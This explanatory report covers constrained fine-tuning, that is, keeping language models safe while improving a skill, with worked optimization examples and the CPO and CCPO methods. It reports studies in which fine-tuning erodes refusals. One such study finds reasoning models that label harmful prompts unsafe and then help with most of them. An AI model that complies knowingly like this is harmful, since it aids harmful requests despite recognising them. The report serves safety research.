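# Constrained fine-tuning: improving a model's usefulness without making it less safe

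## What it means to improve a model without making it less safe

Constrained fine-tuning trains a language model to be more useful at something while keeping a measured amount of harm within a limit. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model that already works. A developer takes a general chat model that already follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests, and trains it on a few thousand more examples of one job, such as school mathematics or legal questions. This is cheap and very common. But the model learned to refuse through training too, and that behavior is stored in the same weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) as everything else it learned, so training on an unrelated job can weaken it.

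In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 2,000 worked answers from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Its maths accuracy rose from 58.2% to 68.4%, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 95.5% to 81.0%. Of the 420 harmful test prompts, it failed to refuse about 19 before training and about 80 after. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous also fell, from 19.8% to 7.3%. Part of the change is therefore a general drop in reluctance, which some users would welcome, but the model still left about four times as many harmful requests unrefused.

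How much safety a model loses depends on the combination of model and training data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of the harmful prompts after the same maths training, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Researchers have known about this problem since 2023, when *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reported that harmless, commonly used datasets can degrade a model's safety, though less than malicious ones do.

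### How training moves a model

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on its examples. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Moving all the weights a short way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss, at least for a short enough move. If θₜ stands for the weights after t steps and f for the loss, one step is

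θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇f(θₜ)

where ∇f is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the move. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at each step would be slow, so developers use a minibatch, a handful of examples that they draw afresh each time. The result is a noisy estimate of the true gradient.

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a target answer, and the loss falls as the model gives the exact words of that answer a higher probability.

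In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly, instead of copying fixed answers. Safe RLHF adds another model that scores harm. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training the language model in RLHF, raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set fraction in one round. PPO needs an extra network to estimate the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids the extra network by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing each score with the group's average. In mathematics and programming, a program that checks the answer can supply the score. This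 is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

KL divergence measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's. For a given prompt x, it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers y that the new model writes, where π and π₀ are the probabilities under the new and the old model. It is zero if the two agree exactly. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a multiple of it from the reward to keep the new model close to the old one. But it is averaged over training prompts, so it can be small on maths problems even if the model's answers about weapons have changed.

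LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the weights instead. It freezes each large weight matrix W, adds the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only those two. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16 (the rank Heimann and Jacob used), this leaves 131,072 trainable numbers rather than 16.8 million.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of training method determines whether a model stays safe, but it isn't conclusive. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models before and after training on five sets of harmful prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics raised the rate of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered it by about 3. However, the supervised result comes from only two models, both trained by other groups on different data, so the comparison doesn't separate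 the effect of the method from that of the data. The reinforcement learning average also combines models that changed in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the 1,000 prompts in the largest set before training and 38.0% after one run. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was much safer to begin with, rose from 9.9% to 15.7% on the same prompts.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found a much larger loss of safety. They compared models trained to reason on maths or code, some by reinforcement learning alone, with the models they came from. The original models complied with under 5% of 313 harmful requests, while the reasoning versions complied with 60% to 95%. Reinforcement learning may well harm safety less on average, but a developer who wants a model to stay safe still has to make safety a condition of training and check that it holds.

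### One goal and three different limits

Let θ be the model's weights, f(θ) a utility loss such as the error on maths problems, and c(θ) a safety cost, a number that goes up with harm. The task is then to

minimize f(θ) subject to c(θ) ≤ b

where b is the safety budget, the highest cost the developer will accept. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, write the problem in this form, with the share of harmful requests that succeed as the cost. "Without making it less safe" could mean this, but it could also mean two other things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

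Suppose the reference model, the one before fine-tuning, gives 40 harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts.

Under a fixed budget of 50, the finished model may give up to 50, ten more than before, so it can become less safe and still pass. A budget of 30 would rule out the reference model. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) ask for an update procedure that is guaranteed to respect the limit whatever data the developer gives it, including none. They point out that such a procedure can exist only if the starting model already meets the limit, and that a procedure that changes nothing then passes trivially. A safety limit doesn't measure whether the model learned anything, so the problem needs f as well as c.

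Under a comparison with the reference model, c(θ) ≤ c(θ₀), the finished model may give at most 40 harmful answers, regardless of how it got there. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) starts from a looser version, which requires the average worsening relative to the reference model to stay below a small tolerance. The comparison separates the harm caused by fine-tuning from failures on prompts that were already hard. But it covers only the total, so a model that fixes 25 of the reference model's 40 failures and fails on 25 new prompts still gives 40 harmful answers and meets the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab's main objection to averages is that they can hide serious regressions on a few prompts in this way.

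The strictest limit is that no step may increase the count: c(θₜ₊₁) ≤ c(θₜ). If an early step lowers the count to 33, no later step may raise it to 34, even though 34 is still below the starting model's count.

| Harmful answers per 1,000: start, middle, end | Finished model within a budget of 50 | Finished model no worse than the reference | No rise at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 44, 48 | yes | no | no |
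| 40, 65, 39 | yes | yes | no |
| 40, 33, 38 | yes | yes | no |
| 40, 37, 35 | yes | yes | yes |

A run that passes the step-by-step test always passes the comparison with the reference model, since a count that never rises cannot end above where it began. But a run can pass the comparison and fail the step-by-step test, as the two middle rows show. The peak of 65 probably doesn't matter much if nobody uses the model until training ends, but it matters quite a lot if the developer might stop early and release the version from the middle of the run.

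### Small permitted rises add up

In practice nobody can enforce "no rise at any step" exactly, because nobody can measure the cost that finely. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 4%, a test on 1,000 fresh prompts will give 40 on average, but anything from about 28 to 52 is unremarkable. A rise from 40 to 41 disappears in that noise. The natural concession is a small tolerance ε per step, c(θₜ₊₁) ≤ c(θₜ) + ε, and this changes the guarantee completely. After T steps, all that follows is

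c(θ_T) ≤ c(θ₀) + Tε

If each training step is allowed to add one harmful answer per 1,000, a model that starts at 40 harmful answers per 1,000 may end at 340 after 300 steps, even though every step passed the safety check.

Figures from Guo, Chen and colleagues' *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) suggest that real drift can be at least this slow. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on harmless Alpaca examples. The original model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the test prompts. After 100 examples the rate was 2.4%, so the model had, if anything, become safer. After 5,000 examples it was 44.8%. (When they updated all the weights instead, 100 harmless examples were enough to undo most refusals.) With a batch size of 32 and five passes over the data, the two LoRA runs took roughly 20 and 785 steps. Averaged over the roughly 765 additional steps, the rise is about half a harmful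 answer per 1,000 prompts per step, too small for any practical test to detect. This is only a rough average, because the runs were separate and the real rise may have been uneven.

The same arithmetic applies to successive releases. If a company lets each new version give five more harmful answers per 1,000 than the last, and then takes the new version as its reference, the rate will rise from 40 to 90 per 1,000 after ten releases. Keeping the original limit in place prevents this. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues keep it when they extend their definition to a series of updates. Each later update must still meet the requirements that applied to the earlier tasks.

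### What the safety cost measures

So far c(θ) has been a count of harmful answers. Most training methods use a different measure, and the choice affects how useful any guarantee is.

The most convenient measure of safety is the loss on refusal examples. The developer collects harmful prompts x with safe answers y and computes −log π(y|x), the negative log-probability that the model gives to y. Entesari and Fazlyab use this loss minus its value under the reference model. The loss changes smoothly with the weights, so training can use its gradient directly. But it measures only the probability of one particular wording. If the probability of a given refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the loss rises by 0.69, whether the lost probability went to a politer refusal or to harmful instructions.

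A classifier's score measures safety more directly, because it grades what the model wrote. Cho and colleagues use a small language model that reads the exchange and returns a number from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful). They also report a judged rate, which is the share of answers that another model labels harmful. The two measures sometimes rank models differently. On 178 prompts that ask for hate speech, one of their supervised models was less safe than its starting model by average score (0.90 against 0.54) but slightly safer by judged rate (5.6% against 6.7%).

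Of the three, only the judged rate is close to what people care about, which is how often the model helps with something harmful. Guo and colleagues define it as the fraction of prompts whose answers the judge labels unsafe. A count of yes-or-no verdicts changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Peng and colleagues, for example, state their limit in terms of successful harmful requests but train with a substitute, a penalty based on the model's internal activity on harmful prompts. Limiting a substitute limits the judged rate only to the extent that the two move together, which needs to be tested each time.

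The judge needs checking too. Heimann and Jacob avoided simple text matching, which looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry", because it misses refusals in fine-tuned models whose style has changed. Yong and Bach's judge graded harm from 1 to 5, and they set the threshold for a harmful answer at 2. This low threshold probably accounts for some of their very high rates. Asking a model whether a request is harmful doesn't show whether it will refuse. Yong and Bach's reasoning models labelled 95% to 99% of the harmful prompts as unsafe, then helped with most of them.

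In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) argue that no single number is enough and report five, including the rate of successful attacks, the refusal rate and the share of answers with the worst harm grade. Their results support this approach. One fine-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B refused 98.1% of the prompts in a standard test, yet about 19% of its answers received the highest or nearly the highest grade for harm. The two figures are hard to reconcile if they describe the same answers, and a developer who looked only at the refusal rate would have missed the discrepancy.

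## When such an update exists and how large a step it allows

Suppose a developer has settled on a safety cost that has a gradient, such as the loss on refusal examples. Every training step then involves two gradients: g_u, the gradient of the utility loss f, and g_c, the gradient of the safety cost c. If the weights move by η times some direction d, and η is small, then

f(θ + ηd) ≈ f(θ) + η(g_u · d)

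c(θ + ηd) ≈ c(θ) + η(g_c · d)

The dot is the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. It is positive when two directions point broadly the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point broadly opposite ways. So the developer needs a direction d with g_u · d < 0, so that the model becomes more useful, and g_c · d ≤ 0, so that it doesn't become less safe.

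### When a safe improving direction exists

There is always such a direction unless

g_u = −λg_c for some λ ≥ 0

This means the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, or the utility gradient is zero and no small step would help anyway.

The proof has two parts. First, if the equation holds, then g_u · d = −λ(g_c · d), which can't be negative when g_c · d is zero or less. Second, if the inner product of the two gradients is zero or positive, ordinary gradient descent (d = −g_u) already works. If it is negative, the step that best improves utility also raises the safety cost, which is called a gradient conflict. Removing the conflicting part of that step still leaves a direction that works, provided the gradients aren't exactly opposite.

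The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier. At a point where the equation holds, letting the cost rise by a small amount would lower the utility loss by λ times that amount.

Take a model with only two weights, x and y, where

f = −x − y and c = x + x² + y²

Training starts at (0,0), where the cost is 0, and the cost must not rise above 0. The gradients there are g_u = (−1,−1) and g_c = (1,0). Gradient descent on the utility loss alone would move along (1,1), which raises the cost. A safe improving direction still exists because the gradients aren't exactly opposite. The points with c ≤ 0 form a disc of radius 0.5 centred on (−0.5, 0), and the start lies on its edge. The best point in the disc is roughly (−0.146, 0.354), where the utility loss is about 0.207 lower than at the start. The two gradients are exactly opposite there, with λ ≈ 1.41.

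Task and safety gradients often conflict in real fine-tuning. *NeuronGuard* (2026), a method for keeping language models safe during fine-tuning, reports that their inner product was negative in a large fraction of steps. But in a model with billions of weights, two gradients computed from different data will almost never be exactly opposed, so a suitable update almost always exists. The harder problem is how much the update can still improve utility once it is constrained to be safe, and how far the model can move before the approximation fails.

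### Feasible directions and Pareto stationarity

In the 1960s, Guus Zoutendijk developed a procedure for finding such directions. *Descent-Net* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one version. At a point that meets all the constraints, the method finds the direction d that lowers the objective fastest, subject to g_c · d ≤ 0 for every constraint that is exactly at its limit, with each entry of d between −1 and 1. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. In the example, it gives d = (0,1).

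The supplement to *Game-Theoretic Mixed H₂/H∞ Control with Sparsity Constraint for Multi-agent Networked Control Systems* (Lian, Chakrabortty and Duel-Hallen, 2019) summarizes a second version, which looks for the direction with the largest rate z at which the objective and the active constraints all fall together. If z is positive, the direction strictly lowers all of them. In the example, this direction is d = (−0.5,1), with z = 0.5. The direction (0,1) improves utility twice as fast, but it is tangent to the safe disc, whereas (−0.5,1) points into it.

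Larson, Menickelly and Zebiane (2026) prove in *A Feasible Direction Method with Active-Set Identification for Derivative-Free Optimization* that this best common rate equals the smallest size of any weighted average of the gradients, where size is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Here equal weights give (0, −0.5), whose size is 0.5, the same as z. If some weighting makes the average zero, no direction lowers everything at once.

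In multi-objective optimization, this is called Pareto stationarity. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, define a point as Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. For two objectives f and c, this is almost the same as the existence condition above. The two differ when g_c is zero, as it can be at the start of fine-tuning. The point is then Pareto stationary, but utility can still improve with no first-order rise in c.

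Some evidence suggests that common improving directions exist in language models for much of training. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. One method they tested, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, moves along the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In the two-weight example, this again gives the direction (−0.5, 1). On one dataset, training for helpfulness alone raised the average helpfulness score from 2.3 to 9.5 but cut the share of harmless answers from 69% to 39%. Multiple-gradient descent raised the score to 7.3 and the harmless share to 80%.

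This result is encouraging, but nearly a third of the starting model's answers were harmful, so it had much more room to become safer than a chat model that fails on 4% of harmful prompts. To save memory, Li and colleagues also used only the last layer's gradients, so the mathematical guarantee that both objectives improve doesn't cover the whole model.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) argues that such exact calculations are infeasible for large models. It estimates that ten objectives and ten billion weights would require about 10¹² operations. A modern GPU can do that many in about a second, so the memory needed for ten full gradients is probably the more serious obstacle. With one utility objective and one safety cost, the developer needs to store only one extra gradient.

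Reaching a Pareto stationary point is also a weaker guarantee than staying within a safety limit. Hu and colleagues prove that update directions lead to such points if they conflict with none of the objectives and are weighted averages of the gradients. But their proof is based on the sum of the objectives, so the safety cost can rise along the way if the utility loss falls by more.

### What slack in a budget changes

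So far we have assumed that the cost c(θ) starts exactly at its limit. With a fixed budget b, the cost may start below the limit, which leaves slack s = b − c(θ). The earlier budget of 50, for example, allowed ten extra harmful answers.

When the safety constraint has slack, meaning it is not yet at its limit, a step in any direction is acceptable if it is short enough. In the example, this includes even the worst direction, (1,1). *An elementary proof of linear programming optimality conditions without using Farkas' lemma* (2014) makes this point about constraints with slack. The duality result of Larson and colleagues gives the same conclusion. Slack adds a penalty to any weighting that puts weight on the safety cost, so the total can reach zero only where the utility gradient is zero.

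Only the fixed budget provides this help. Training starts with no slack if the limit is the reference model's own cost, and every step starts with no slack if the cost may not rise from one step to the next.

Slack also causes a practical difficulty. Zoutendijk's original method ignores a constraint until it reaches its limit, so with a tiny amount of slack left the method may choose a direction that runs straight into the limit. The permitted step is then tiny, and the next one may be too. Zhou and colleagues describe how this "jamming" can prevent the method from converging. Topkis and Veinott's remedy is to require

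g_c · d ≤ Ms

for a constant M, so that the cost may rise at a rate proportional to the remaining slack. If the cost is linear, every step up to 1/M then stays within the budget.

The safety cost is nonlinear, both for a language model and in the example. With a slack of 0.01 and M = 10, the direction (0.1,1) meets the condition exactly. A step of 0.1 along it adds 0.0201 to the cost, about twice the slack, because the cost curves upward. If the cost were linear, the step would use up exactly the slack.

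### Removing the conflicting part of the step

When there is no slack and the gradients conflict, a natural choice is the direction closest to ordinary gradient descent that doesn't raise the cost to first order:

minimize ‖d + g_u‖² subject to g_c · d ≤ 0

where ‖ · ‖ is the length of a vector. The solution has the form d = −g_u − μg_c, with μ just large enough to make g_c · d zero. Solving for μ gives

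d = −g_u + ((g_u · g_c)/‖g_c‖²) g_c

This projection splits the gradient-descent step into a part along the cost gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and keeps only the perpendicular part. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the same formula to language models and then adds a step in the safe direction.

In the example, g_u · g_c = −1 and ‖g_c‖² = 1, so the step (1,1) becomes (0,1), and the first-order rate of utility improvement drops from 2 to 1. In general, the rate drops from ‖g_u‖² to ‖g_u‖² sin²ψ, where ψ is the angle between the two gradients. The new rate is positive unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, which completes the proof of the existence condition.

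### Why the projected step still raises the cost

The projected direction has g_c · d = 0, so to first order nothing happens to the cost. But a real step has a finite length, and the gradient changes along the way. Suppose the gradient of c changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then

c(θ + ηd) ≤ c(θ) + η(g_c · d) + (L/2)η²‖d‖²

This is the smoothness bound, and L is the bound on curvature. For the projected direction, the middle term is zero, which leaves only the positive last term. An upper bound doesn't prove that the cost rises, but if the cost curves upward along d, it does rise, however short the step. In the example, a step of η along (0,1) adds exactly η² to the cost, so a step of 0.1 adds 0.01. No step size is safe, because (0,1) is tangent to the safe disc and any step along it leaves the disc.

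The remedy is to choose a direction that lowers the cost at some rate m > 0, so that g_c · d = −m. This m is the safety margin. The smoothness bound then keeps the cost at or below its starting value as long as

η ≤ 2m/(L‖d‖²)

For d = (−0.2, 1), the margin is 0.2, ‖d‖² is 1.04 and L is 2, so the largest safe step is about 0.192. For d = (−0.5, 1), the largest safe step is 0.4.

A larger margin makes each unit of movement less useful, but it also lets the model move further. In the example, the longer step more than makes up for the slower improvement. The largest safe step along (−0.2,1) lowers the utility loss by 0.154, and the largest along (−0.5,1) lowers it by 0.2, close to the maximum of 0.207 within the disc. A developer who compared directions only by their rate of improvement would choose (−0.2,1) and get the smaller reduction.

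Larson and colleagues found a similar benefit on standard optimization test problems. Their method uses the common rate of improvement to keep trial steps away from the limit. Its steps met the constraints far more often than those of a comparable method whose steps may reach a straight-line approximation of the limit. They still check every constraint at the new point before accepting a step, and shorten the step if it violates a constraint the search had already taken into account. This works because they can compute the constraints exactly. A language-model developer can do the same with the loss on a fixed set of refusal examples, but not with a noisy count of harmful answers.

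### What happens when the cost gradient is wrong

The margin must also cover errors in the gradient itself. Developers estimate g_c from a limited number of safety examples, and those examples may omit some kinds of harm altogether. Let e be the largest possible length of the error. In the worst case the error points straight along d, and it then adds e‖d‖ to the rate at which the cost changes. The safe step becomes

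η ≤ 2(m − e‖d‖)/(L‖d‖²)

If m is no bigger than e‖d‖, the bound allows no step at all.

Suppose the true cost in the example also contains 0.3y, which the developer's tests miss. The true gradient at the start is (1, 0.3), while the measured one is (1, 0), so e = 0.3. Along (−0.2, 1) the measured cost falls at a rate of 0.2, but the true cost rises at a rate of 0.1, so a step of any size in that direction is harmful. Along (−0.5, 1) the true cost still falls, at a rate of 0.2, and steps up to 0.16 are safe. The formula gives a lower limit, about 0.132, because it allows for an error in the worst possible direction.

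| Direction | Utility gain per unit of η | Largest safe η, measured cost | Largest safe η, true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), gradient descent | 2 | none | none |
| (0, 1), projection | 1 | none | none |
| (−0.2, 1) | 0.8 | 0.192 | none |
| (−0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

A direction that is robust to the missing term gains half as much per unit of η as the projected direction. If the error is as large as the measured gradient, no direction has enough margin, because g_c could point anywhere.

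*Safe Zeroth-Order Optimization Using Linear Programs* (2023) builds a margin into the search by requiring every constraint close to its limit to fall at a minimum rate, which is reduced as the method converges. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set the step length from noisy measurements. They choose a step that leaves at least half of the slack unused, based on a cautiously low estimate of the slack and a cautiously high estimate of how fast the cost could change. For the direction (0,1) and a slack of 0.01, this rule would allow a step of about 0.071 if the measurements were exact, which would add 0.005 to the cost.

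The guarantee holds with high probability at every step, but only under strict conditions. The developer must know the curvature bound and how large the measurement errors can be. Averaging more measurements reduces random noise but doesn't remove a bias such as the missing 0.3y. The starting model must also be strictly inside the limit. A model that starts at the limit has no slack, so the permitted step is zero. The method therefore can't enforce "no worse than the reference model" when training starts from the reference model. It may also need many measurements, because for general curved problems the number in the analysis grows as 1/ε⁷, where ε is the accuracy of the final solution. Halving ε multiplies that number by 128.

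L may be the hardest number to obtain for language models, because it has to hold along the whole step and can change during training. Guo and colleagues measured the sharpness of the safety loss, the largest eigenvalue of its Fisher information matrix, before and after fine-tuning a version of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's outputs, and is used here to estimate curvature. In one weight matrix in the last layer, sharpness rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with only 1.2 for a science question-answering task. If the curvature of the whole safety cost grew as much as it did in that weight matrix, a safe step at the end of training would be about a tenth as long as at the beginning. But sharpness fell in the middle layers, so the figure for one weight matrix can't be used as L.

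The same study gives a reason to doubt that avoiding conflict at the start is enough. Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data, then updated all the weights of the standard Llama model on them. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 52.7% of the test prompts, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. With a second way of ranking examples, the low-conflict set did better than the random one on two versions of the model and worse on the third. They conclude that conflict affects how much safety a model loses but isn't necessary for the loss. The study tested data selection, so it doesn't show what projection at every step would have done. But it fits the smoothness bound, under which a first-order check at the starting weights reveals little about the model some 25 steps later.

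### Cone-constrained policy optimization

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) proposes a way to get a margin automatically. The method, cone-constrained policy optimization (CCPO), comes from reinforcement learning for control, where a policy chooses actions such as how hard to brake. The utility is the total reward. The safety cost is a score between 0 and 1 for future constraint violations, with later violations counting for less.

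Let u = −g_u be the direction that improves utility fastest and v = −g_c the direction that lowers risk fastest. Ordinary projection corrects only u. CCPO corrects both whenever they conflict:

u⁺ = u − ((u · v)/‖v‖²) v

v⁺ = v − ((v · u)/‖u‖²) u

The first corrected direction improves utility without changing risk to first order, and the second lowers risk without changing utility. Any sum of the two directions with positive weights therefore improves utility and lowers risk. These sums form the cone in the method's name. Hao and colleagues choose the weights so that both parts contribute equally to the length of the update, which prevents the larger gradient from dominating.

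If ψ is the angle between u and v, and α and β are the two weights, the rates of improvement are

utility: α‖u‖² sin²ψ

risk: β‖v‖² sin²ψ

Both are positive, so there is always a margin, but it gets very small as the two directions approach exact opposition. The value of sin²ψ falls from 0.5 at 135 degrees to 0.03 at 170 degrees. Close to 180 degrees, CCPO switches from improving both objectives to lowering risk alone.

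The safe step size η doesn't depend on the angle ψ. Hao and colleagues prove that each conflicting update improves utility and lowers risk if η is below both 1/(2L_task) and 1/(2L_risk), where L_task bounds the curvature of the reward and L_risk bounds the curvature of the risk. The margin shrinks with sin²ψ, but the squared length of the update shrinks at least as fast, and the limit on η depends on the ratio of the two. Under severe conflict, the same η produces a much shorter movement and a much smaller gain.

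In the two-weight example, CCPO's direction is about (−0.293, 0.707). It points exactly at the best point in the safe disc, which the model would reach at η = 0.5. This happens because the disc is round, and with a real safety cost the direction need not point at the best safe point. The theorem allows steps only up to 0.25, so its bound is conservative by a factor of two here.

The theorem assumes exact gradients. If we put the missing 0.3y back into the true cost, a step of 0.2, well within the limit, lowers the measured cost by 0.035 but raises the true cost by 0.007. The bound on η has no term for gradient error, and the tolerable error shrinks as conflict gets worse. For CCPO's direction, the earlier condition, m > e‖d‖, requires e to be less than ‖g_c‖ cos(ψ/2). That limit is about 38% of the gradient's length at 135 degrees, but below 9% at 170 degrees. Hao and colleagues assume that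 sampling errors vanish as estimates improve, which leaves open what happens with an ordinary minibatch.

The experiments use sampled gradients, so they show how the method performs outside the theorem's conditions. The simplest one simulates a car that must brake before an obstacle, with a penalty for things like braking effort and speed. After 1,600 updates, CCPO stopped the car in time from all 15 starting positions, with a penalty on average 1.05% above the lowest possible. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), an older method that limits expected harm at each update, also stopped it in time from every position, but its penalty was on average 39.44% above the lowest possible. Three other methods each failed to stop the car in time from at least one position.

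Hao and colleagues also tested CCPO on four simulated robot tasks that require reaching goals while avoiding hazards. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation, then the average reward, over the last tenth of training. PCRPO is an earlier method that also projects conflicting gradients, and FRI learns which states are safe.

| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
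| CCPO | 4.9%, 23.7 | 0.5%, 28.6 | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.5%, 13.9 |
| PCRPO | 42.8%, 22.0 | 11.9%, 24.9 | 16.8%, 8.8 | 6.6%, 15.2 |
| CPO | 50.2%, 22.4 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 26.1%, 17.7 |
| FRI | 4.8%, 18.1 | 6.6%, 30.7 | 8.3%, 10.1 | 83.6%, 25.9 |

CCPO had the lowest violation rate on three tasks and nearly the lowest on PointGoal. It gave up some reward for this, most clearly on RacecarGoal. CCPO differs from most of its competitors in both how it measures risk and how it combines gradients, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The better risk score could account for much of the advantage.

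Hao and colleagues did not test CCPO on language models. Using it there would require a reliable safety gradient and an estimate of L for a model with billions of weights. It would also mean accepting that CCPO gives up some utility to lower risk further whenever the gradients conflict, even if the model is already well within its safety budget.

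## Constrained Policy Optimization: limiting harm at every training step

CPO, an older alternative to CCPO, comes from robotics, where a machine learning by trial and error can cause damage during training. A factory arm might hit someone before it learns to move safely. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) therefore wanted every policy produced during training to stay within the safety limit. Earlier methods with an adjustable penalty on harm could guarantee this only for the final policy. CPO was the first general method for training neural networks that came with a guarantee for each update, though a loose one.

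### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the policy sees the current state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The new state depends only on the current state and the action. The policy's overall score is its expected discounted reward

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, and makes later rewards count for less.

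A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost at each step, such as 1 for every step in a dangerous area. J_C(π) is the same discounted sum with costs in place of rewards, and the task is to

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

This is the fixed budget from the start of the report.

### One update, step by step

The only sure way to learn a new policy's cost is to run it, which is what a safe method has to avoid until it has some reason to trust the policy. CPO instead estimates the cost from data that the old policy collected. It uses the cost advantage A_C(s,a), which is the extra future cost of taking action a once in state s and then going back to the old policy. The estimate for a new policy is

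J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s,a)]/(1 − γ)

where π_k is the old policy, the states come from the old policy and the actions from the new one. This is correct to first order. But it leaves out the fact that the new policy will reach different states. A car that brakes a little later arrives at the next bend faster than it ever did before, and the old data contain no such bends.

Each update starts by running the current policy for tens of thousands of steps. From these data CPO estimates the reward gradient g_r, the cost gradient g_c and the Fisher information matrix H. It then looks for the weight change Δ that solves

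maximize g_r · Δ subject to J_C(π_k) + g_c · Δ ≤ b and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

The reward and the cost are now linear approximations. The last condition defines the trust region by approximately limiting the average KL divergence between the old and new policies to δ.

The solution has the form

Δ = sH⁻¹(g_r − λg_c)

so CPO only has to find two numbers, the step length s and the Lagrange multiplier λ. This is the dual problem, and with a single constraint it has an exact formula. The humanoid robot's policy in the 2017 experiments had about 9,000 weights, so H had about 81 million entries. Achiam and colleagues avoided inverting it by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g_r and H⁻¹g_c through repeated multiplications by H.

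Sometimes the policy is already so far over the limit that no point in the trust region satisfies the linearized constraint. This happens when the excess cost is larger than √(2δ g_cᵀH⁻¹g_c), the most that one update can remove according to the approximation. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step,

Δ = −√(2δ/(g_cᵀH⁻¹g_c)) H⁻¹g_c

which goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers the cost fastest.

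Finally, a backtracking line search shortens the proposed step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. This corrects some of the error from the straight-line approximation, but not the error from unfamiliar states, because the search reuses the old policy's data.

The two-weight example shows what the update does without a line search. Let H be the identity matrix, so that distance is Euclidean, and let δ be 0.01. Each update can then move the weights by up to 0.141. The first update goes from (0,0) to (0, 0.141), again in the projected direction, with λ = 1. Curvature raises the cost to 0.02, just over the limit of 0. The second update is meant to bring the cost back to 0, but it reaches about (−0.057, 0.271), where the cost is again 0.02. Each full-length step removes the existing excess, but curvature adds the same amount back, so the model stays slightly over the limit without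 drifting further.

If a line search could measure this cost exactly, it would reject the first step at every length, since any move along (0,1) raises the cost, and training would never leave its starting point. CPO has no built-in safety margin, and Achiam and colleagues recommend adding one by limiting a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost.

### A very loose bound

Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves the original trust-region problem, before the straight-line approximations, then

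J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one.

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is about 1,400. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so even the most dangerous policy possible would satisfy the bound. With the 2017 paper's discount factor of 0.995, the excess is about 5,600 and the largest possible cost is 200. To reduce the excess to 1 in the first case, with ε unchanged, δ would have to be about two million times smaller.

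The formula is still useful for showing where the error comes from. The excess shrinks as the trust region gets smaller and grows quickly with the time over which actions have consequences. The formula doesn't depend on the number of updates. Every update has the same target budget b, so the errors don't add up as they do when each step may be slightly worse than the last. The bound doesn't cover recovery steps, though.

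For a language model, the bound depends on what counts as an action. If the whole answer is one action, the model doesn't influence which prompt comes next, so unfamiliar states add no error to the estimate of the new policy's harm. In the formula, γ is 0 and the bound on the excess is zero. If every word is an action and later words count fully, γ is 1 and the bound is infinite. Even when the whole answer is one action, the developer has to deal with sampling error, the straight-line approximation and a harm score that may be wrong.

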